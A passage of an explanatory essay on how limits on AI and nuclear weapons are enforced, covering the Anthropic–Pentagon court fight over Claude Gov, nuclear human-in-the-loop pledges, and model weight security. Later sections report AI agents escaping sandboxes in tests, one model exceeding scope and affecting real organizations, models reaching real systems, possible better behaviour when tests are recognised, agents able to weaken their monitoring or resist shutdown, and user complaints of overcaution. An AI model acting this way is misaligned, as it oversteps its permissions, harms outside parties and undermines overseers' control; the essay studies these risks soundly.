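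She is probably right, but the lack of codes also influenced the politics. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the 1990 declaration, explained that any nuclear force in Ukraine would be tied to Russia's control system, so that "by being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence". Kravchuk asked why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a launch somebody else had decided on. Without the codes, the missiles looked more like a foreign garrison than a national arsenal, and a government that wanted to be free of Moscow had good reason to want them gone.

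Few people in Kyiv in the early 1990s expected a major war with Russia. Pifer thinks that if they had, Ukraine might well have made a different choice. It would then have been determined to break the locks, and by published estimates this would have taken a year and a half at most.

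## Claude at the Pentagon: use limits written into a contract

Only a contract kept the US Department of Defense from using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department had everything it needed to use Claude for both, whereas Ukraine could not fire the missiles it had because Moscow kept the codes. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those limits. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued.

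The lawsuits forced Anthropic to explain publicly what it can do to a model once the government has it. The fullest account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed, with few exceptions.

### Three layers, and what remained of them in Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security work, which it accesses through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

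Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It also runs safeguards alongside the model that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

Claude Gov has no safeguard that can intervene in what the model does. Its monitor only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

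The usage policy applied to the Pentagon in a looser form than to the public. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

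Lin wrote less about the training. Claude Gov is a trained model, so this layer must exist in some form, but she did not describe how its training differs from that of the commercial version, or whether it makes Claude Gov decline either of the two uses. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. Avoiding such refusals is presumably one reason to have a government version.

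| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Whose willingness it needs in Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes, details not public | Anthropic's, each time it trains a new version |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect, and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores only | That of whoever on the government side can read the scores |
| Usage policy | Yes | Yes, with fewer restrictions | The Pentagon's and its contractors' |

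The custodian is the Pentagon, together with the contractors and cloud companies that run the model for it. Both disputed limits were entirely compliance-dependent by the custodian test. Anthropic was in a weaker position than the sentry on the German runway, who had a rifle and could see the aircraft move. If an official had used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. The company could then have gone to court or declined to supply the next version.

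Such a limit can still affect what officials do. Government lawyers read contracts, and most officials don't set out to breach them. The Pentagon fought to remove the two clauses, which suggests that it expected to be bound by them. Nothing in Lin's ruling indicates that the Pentagon ever broke them.

### "Any lawful use"

The dispute grew out of a negotiation in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two in dispute. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

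Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a mainly technical reason for the limit on weapons. The company judged that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A tyre maker that rates a tyre for a certain speed is in a similar position, since it knows the tyre better than the driver does but isn't trying to drive the car.

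His argument about surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it was mostly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". That may well be true, but it is harder for a supplier to settle than a technical question. If Congress has left something legal, it is fair to ask why a company should forbid it. The company can reply that it is only declining to sell, which it is normally free to do.

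Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating the company as both dangerous and essential.

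Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Two episodes had made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility, but a commander would have to phone a supplier during a battle and hope someone answered. American officers had once had a similar worry, that a PAL code might never arrive.

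In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal, media reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use. Lin noted that Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

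### A label from two laws

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

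Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines that risk more broadly, which later decided the appeal.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael had signed the day before. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared that the model would drift as Anthropic fed it new data, and that the department would be running a black box with hidden biases or backdoors. He argued that Anthropic was insisting on its terms to give itself "an operational veto".

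Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This is hard to reconcile with the memo, because people seldom try to close a deal with a supplier they expect to sabotage their weapons.

### Whether Anthropic had a kill switch

Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" It submitted declarations from its chief science officer and its head of government sales explaining why, and the Pentagon did not rebut them.

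Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no part in running it after that. The model doesn't learn from use, so it can't drift. Anthropic can't change it, shut it down, or read what the Pentagon types into it. Each new version of Claude is a different model, which Anthropic has to train and the customer has to install in place of the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before they approve it.

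This answer applies only to models that run on someone else's systems. Anthropic can cut off customers who reach Claude through its own servers without any special switch, but it gave up that power over Claude Gov when it delivered the model to the government.

The Pentagon then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude "before or during a military operation". In another declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only new versions of the model. By the time of Lin's ruling, government lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They said the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update.

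Lin treated the switch as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. She may be right about the motives, but the second fear is more serious than the first. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads ordinary program code, so a customer mostly has to learn what the model does by trying it. If someone planted a fault that affects one request in 100,000, testers who tried 10,000 typical requests would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The Pentagon does test Claude on the situations it plans to use it in, and it gave Lin no evidence that these tests would miss anything. That lack of evidence was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't establish that testing would catch a careful saboteur.

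The argument is flawed because it applies equally to every other AI supplier. Lin wrote that the government had conceded this, and that its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust. But a company's willingness to sign an "any lawful use" clause is poor evidence that it is trustworthy, because a company that meant to sabotage the Pentagon would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

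### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals judges declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. As a result, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

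The law firm Jones Walker reported that the appeals judges also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. They were right to ask, and the answer is different before delivery than after.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the older law is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a company which openly argues about contract terms is not an adversary. The government's lawyers no longer defended Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from someone else.

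The D.C. Circuit had seemed less sympathetic. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic, because the company still shapes how Claude behaves when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using models that are "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*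 (2026) also quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, and she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

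The courts reached different results because they disagreed over whether a supplier that openly restricts its product belongs in the same category as one that secretly damages it. They disagreed less about Claude itself. Neither found that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it, and nobody disputes that the company decides how the next one is trained. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

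Henderson seems to have the better argument on that point. If "manipulate" doesn't require deceit, it could cover almost any refusal that a developer trains into a model, however openly. The majority's sobering prospect has little to do with the limits in dispute, because a contract clause can't shut a model down. The fear makes sense only as a prediction that a company willing to lose its Pentagon business over two limits might one day train those limits into the model. That prediction isn't absurd, but the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's offer to leave.

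The majority replied that declining to buy from Anthropic directly would not remove its models from the Pentagon, because they also arrive inside other companies' products. The judges held that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" and did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem.

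On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only the label under the 2018 law stands, not the one under the older law.

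### The customer's objection to a limit it cannot break

To enforce its two limits, Anthropic would have needed a way to block Claude while the Pentagon was using it, which is roughly the kill switch Michael feared. Without one, the company had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. Its best defence in court was that it had no control over the model, but that also meant admitting that its limits held only as long as the Pentagon respected them.

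The Pentagon's objection to an enforceable limit is reasonable, whatever its motives were in this case. It applies the "always" half of always/never to software, because any automatic safeguard will sometimes block a legitimate request. If a safeguard wrongly stops one legitimate request in 1,000, and an operation depends on 5,000 of them, it will stop about five, possibly at the worst moment.

It also matters who holds the codes. The Pentagon accepted locks on its nuclear weapons when its own commanders held the codes. A private company that could unlock or block a military system would be different, because voters did not elect it and generals cannot command it. Britain would have had a similar worry about an American-made lock on its Trident missiles.

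Some of this objection would disappear if the government held the key itself. Claude Gov already produces risk scores, and the Pentagon could give them to an inspector outside the unit that uses the model, or let that inspector block certain uses. Either step would make it harder for a lone analyst to spy on Americans. But Anthropic wanted its limits to bind the whole department, including the Secretary, and an inspector who answers to the Secretary couldn't enforce them against the Secretary. An inspector who reported to Congress or a court might be able to, although the Pentagon would probably object to that veto too.

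### What training can hold

Training is the only layer delivered as part of the model. A refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude Gov would keep working inside a sealed military network without the company's help or knowledge, and it wouldn't fade, because the delivered model doesn't change by itself. A user who wanted to break the rule would have the model but would still need to bypass the refusal. By the custodian test, this layer is therefore at least partly self-enforcing, though bypassing it may be easy.

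A dispute about the public version of Claude in November 2026 illustrates the difference. Users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research, and Anthropic called it overcaution. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", when its servers are handling a request. But it had limited some of the research skills of its Fable 5.2 model in training. A copy of the model moved off Anthropic's servers would no longer be subject to restrictions applied at serving time, but it would still lack any skill the model never acquired.

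The complaints also lend some support to the Pentagon's worry about black boxes. Experienced users could see that the model was doing poor work, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a deliberate limit, too much caution or a mistake. One of them, Pietro Schirano, got around the problem by building a tool that sends such work to other companies' models. The Pentagon can do the same, so a limit that one developer trains into its own model restricts the customer only as long as no other company sells a model that is as good.

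Even a developer with no competitors would find it hard to train these limits into a model. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person approves the strike, and a model asked to identify a vehicle in a photograph may be unable to tell. Mass surveillance can consist of many requests that each look like ordinary intelligence work. Claude Gov was allowed to analyse foreign intelligence, so it would also have to determine which people in its files were Americans. Training might get a model to refuse someone who openly asks for help with a forbidden project, but it can't enforce a rule that depends on information the model doesn't have. That is probably part of why Anthropic wrote these limits into a contract.

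Restrictions trained into a model also depend on the developer's willingness to keep them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a way to bypass the model by pressuring the company. If the government can compel a developer to supply a version without restrictions, even refusals that no user could get past will last only until the developer delivers that version.

Most of Anthropic's remaining influence also comes from the next delivery, because it can't do anything about the Claude that the Pentagon already has. AI models go out of date within months, and the D.C. Circuit majority was right that the military can't stay with an old one for long. When a new version is due, Anthropic decides what to train into it and whether to supply it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic's influence then depends on how much the Pentagon wants the new model, and Hegseth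 had already told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

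## AI agents and nuclear decisions: pledges, instructions and withheld permissions

A contract limits what people do with a model, as Anthropic's with the Pentagon did, but it doesn't bind an AI agent, which may do something neither the developer nor the customer wanted.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort its invoices but doesn't want it to pay them. The directors can promise their auditors that no AI will make payments. They can tell the agent not to pay, or choose a model whose developer trained it to leave payments to people. Or they can choose not to give the agent the bank password.

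| Restriction | What blocks the act if someone or something tries it | Whose willingness it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People promise not to let the AI act | Nothing | That of the people who promised, and their successors |
| The AI has instructions or training not to act | Nothing outside the model | The AI's own |
| The AI lacks the access that the act requires | The missing password, code or connection | That of the people who control access |

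An instruction restricts the AI itself. If the agent has the bank password, it is the custodian, and the money is safe only as long as the agent complies. The same is true of training. A refusal trained into Claude may stop a user who wants to bypass it, but by the custodian test it is not a barrier to Claude.

Applied loosely to software, "willingness" here means what a model's training and instructions lead it to do when nothing blocks the forbidden act. The threat of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee from breaking a rule, but it is far from clear that any such threat works on a model. Developers therefore have to rely on training and then test whether it worked.

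### Promises about nuclear use

Governments have mostly made promises about the use of AI in nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which weighs the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear forces, says that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. It calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a "misleading caricature". Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

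AI is more likely to affect what leaders know when they decide. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects that AI could change how these systems process, verify and present information.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the main pledges, which cover different stages of a decision.

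| Date | Who | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | The same, for the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
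| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions |
| May 2026 | Trump administration | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions |

Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states now accept some version of the idea. The American law declares a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, but it does not ban anything outright.

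The Trump administration kept the American pledge in its May 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". The omission may be only an abbreviation, but if it was deliberate, it leaves more room to automate the steps that lead up to a decision. The Pentagon does not plan to write a new posture review that might clarify this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

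Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Unlike the 2024 statement, this extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it requires less human control, since a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They may work it out in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the two governments agreed in September to set up (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

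In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. The defence act was not yet law on 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

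A statute would be harder to abandon than a President's statement, because Congress would have to repeal it and officials could face consequences for ignoring it. It would still be compliance-dependent by the custodian test, since a law doesn't remove anything the military needs to connect an AI to its command systems.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

Under a definition the Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons in general, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person to select and authorize specific targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. This works fairly well for someone at a drone's controls, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a President is in the loop, because he depends on other people and machines for nearly everything he knows about an attack.

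*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical command system that, with no people involved, turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision, so the arrangement technically satisfies the pledges. But the leader can judge the recommendation only by the system's own output, and people tend to defer to computers even when they have other evidence.

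Suppose, for illustration, that on any given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance that the system wrongly reports one is one in 10,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. A leader needs a separate source of information to recognize a false alarm. Without one, he may not try to question an alarm that comes with a high stated confidence.

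The United States had a false alarm of this kind in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. The same article argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the sensor data to recognize the false alarm. A pledge to keep a human in control would be much more useful if it guaranteed that the human had information from other sources and the time to use it.

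*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states broadly accept human control but have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. They also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. For the United States, it includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces, while in China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems. Russia opposes the use of phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. That objection is reasonable, but waiting for perfect definitions may prevent any agreement.

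The pledges are most believable about the final decision. Leaders rarely want to give up their power over war and peace, so promising to keep it is easy. They have more reason to use AI for warning and analysis, because a military that understands a crisis sooner may gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026). Su and colleagues think such advantages could keep states inclined to add more AI.

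A government that broke its promise would also be hard to catch. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a determined government could easily disguise what the code is for. The article concludes that nobody could verify an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. If so, these promises depend on people's willingness to keep them, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

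### A signal that a person must enter

American nuclear weapon design includes one published requirement for a human act. Modern safety requirements call for two independent safety barriers in each weapon, one of which opens only for a signal that indicates human intent. The Department of Defense says this signal "cannot be stored in the weapon and must be entered by a human".

The department describes this safety feature under the prevention of accidental detonation and treats use control separately. The signal has to be one that lightning or static electricity will not imitate, and engineers design the barrier so that the chance of a natural source opening it by accident is far less than one in a million. The feature distinguishes deliberate acts from accidents but does not establish that a deliberate act is lawful, since a thief who tried to set off a stolen weapon would also be acting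 deliberately.

The requirement is still probably the closest thing in the public record to a human in the loop that is more than a promise. If a military put an AI inside a weapon, the AI would not find the signal there, so the restriction would enforce itself. It would be much weaker against an AI that could operate the equipment people use to enter the signal, since nothing in the published description suggests that a weapon can distinguish a person's input from a machine's. Whether a person continues to enter the signal depends on the people who design and approve that equipment.

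The coded locks offer more protection, even though their designers were thinking of people. An AI in a Minuteman launch centre or on an American missile submarine would have to wait for a code from outside, as the crews do. But an AI with control of a command post that already has the codes might have everything it needs for a launch, so access to the command post is the important permission to withhold.

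All these devices take effect after the decision to launch. If a false warning convinced the President that missiles were on their way, he would give the order, the codes would go out, and the locks would open as intended. Withholding access can keep an AI from launching a missile, but not from misleading the person who is allowed to launch one.

Proposals to address that problem focus on the steps before the order. In its September editorial, the Arms Control Association suggested that governments discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. It also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation so that leaders have more time to question a warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.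 The 1992 American review is an encouraging precedent because it led the Navy to accept locks it had resisted for decades.

### Agents that could have broken the rules

Software agents now provide a record of how an AI behaves when it has the means to do something forbidden, which nuclear history does not. Companies often run these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws that let an agent past these limits, so developers want to know what a model will do if it finds one.

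Anthropic built a test of sandbox escape called Siren. It gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something that would help with the task outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models did.

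Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. The company says the model was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Much of this improvement in compliance presumably comes from better training. But a model that gave in to only 3 percent of such temptations would still give in about 30 times if it met 1,000 of them. Ordinary work should present far fewer, since the testers created these temptations on purpose.

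The improvement may also be smaller than it looks if models behave better when they recognize a test, because their test results would then be weak evidence of how they usually behave.

O’Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple instructions and other measures at the time of use, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report weaknesses, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96 percent less often. At best, this would cut a rate of one in four to one in a hundred. Such measures rely on the model to comply, which it usually does, and they are worth having where an occasional violation does little harm.

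A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a worse outcome. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

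At the time, the institute routinely gave models internet access in its hacking tests and relied on them not to misuse it. It now withholds that access by default.

A company may also monitor an agent because it isn't sure the agent will comply. But if the agent has enough access to weaken the monitoring, the monitoring also depends on the agent's compliance. Companies can probably withhold that access with little disruption, because few agents need to change their own monitoring to do their work.

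### Access that people thought they had withheld

Withheld access also fails, often because of a human mistake. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Anthropic had started checking for such incidents after OpenAI reported on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

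In Anthropic's cases, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, it was actually connected. The testers believed they had set up a self-enforcing restriction, but they had only told Claude that one existed. This statement may even have done harm if it led Claude to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

Anthropic also took about seven months to notice that one of its models had entered someone else's system. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a set of records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August the company found this incident, the fourth it had identified, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

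OpenAI's incident had a different cause. The models found a previously unknown software flaw in the test environment. How hard a software barrier is to defeat depends on the skill of whatever is trying to get past it, so a sandbox that would have contained an agent in 2024 may not contain one now. This was less of a problem for nuclear locks, because the crews did not get much better at opening them from one year to the next.

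In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

### Why people grant the access anyway

O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that each permission makes an agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful. A company that wants an agent to repair its website has to let it read the code, change it and run it. If the agent can only read the code, it can suggest a repair, but an employee has to make it. If it can also publish its changes, the company saves the employee's time but risks showing every customer a broken page.

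Requiring a person to approve only the dangerous steps is a compromise, but it can still produce too many requests to review carefully. Suppose one step in fifty needs approval and a task takes 200 steps. Each task then stops four times, and someone who supervises fifty agents gets 200 requests for every round of tasks. If nearly all of them are harmless, the supervisor will start to approve them without reading, and will then be in the loop only nominally, like the leader who is given a confident recommendation.

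In many of its products, Anthropic uses an automatic alternative called auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. This works more like a lock than an instruction does, because it can block an action whatever the agent is trying to do. It resembles the two-person rule, with software as the second person. But it can block only the bad actions it recognizes, and if a similar model does the checking, both models may make the same mistake for the same reason.

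The people who grant permissions also don't bear all the risk. An employee who gives an agent broad access benefits immediately by getting his work done. If the agent then enters another company's systems, that company suffers too, though it had no say in granting the access. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people are reluctant to remove one in case something important depends on it. The Strategic Air Command reportedly made a similar choice about the Minuteman code.

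Withholding access can still be practical. It barely limits an agent's usefulness when the forbidden act is unrelated to its work, as when an agent that handles military payrolls has no access to nuclear command systems. It limits usefulness most when the useful act and the harmful one need the same permission. An agent that can delete old files can also delete the wrong ones, and a password can't block one without blocking the other.

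### Stopping an agent

When people can't withhold access from an AI agent without losing its benefit, they may at least want to be able to stop it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence act would require that human operators be able to supervise a military AI system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed.

A developer can also train a model to accept shutdown, so that stopping it depends partly on the model's compliance. This helps because an agent with broad permissions may be able to interfere with attempts to stop it. But a company that can revoke an agent's passwords or turn off its server doesn't need the agent's compliance, as long as the agent can't reach those controls. The training matters most for an agent that already has too much access, but a failure of training would also do the most damage in that case. A company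 can use both methods, much as the military screens missile officers for reliability and still keeps the launch code from them.

An off switch also works only if someone notices in time that they should use it. An agent can take many steps while its supervisor reads one report. Stopping it halfway can itself cause damage, for example if it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system. A supervisor who knows this will hesitate, particularly if the agent has always finished safely before.

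## Model weights: guarded by a developer or released with safeguards inside

Turning off the server that runs an AI agent works only if nobody else has a copy of the model. Anyone who does can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't shut it off, monitor it or enforce contract terms. Some developers therefore guard the model's weights, while others publish them. A few researchers have tried to build restrictions into the weights themselves.

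Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk assessment. Fable 5 runs behind broader classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block some of them. Mythos 5 is available only to invited organizations. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos without Fable's classifiers, so both restrictions depend on guarding the file.

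### Why the weights cannot stay encrypted

Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key. It protects weights on a disk or in transit between data centres, but a chip running the model has to multiply its input by the unencrypted weights. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are much too slow for large models, so a readable copy of the weights has to exist somewhere whenever the model is running.

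A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without ever being unlocked, but an AI company earns money only while its model is running, so the model's weights are always unlocked somewhere.

Confidential computing narrows the gap by making the weights readable only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. The owner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever holds the key. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, lists candidate projects from February 2026. One was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout its research. Another was a trial in which even its own researchers would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. The company chose two other projects.

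Anthropic also shares custody of its model weights with other companies. It offers its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Claude Gov runs on Amazon's classified clouds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) requires outside partners to have equivalent security, including approval controls and protection against insiders. For Anthropic, this part of the protection depends on its partners keeping their promises.

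### What stops one employee

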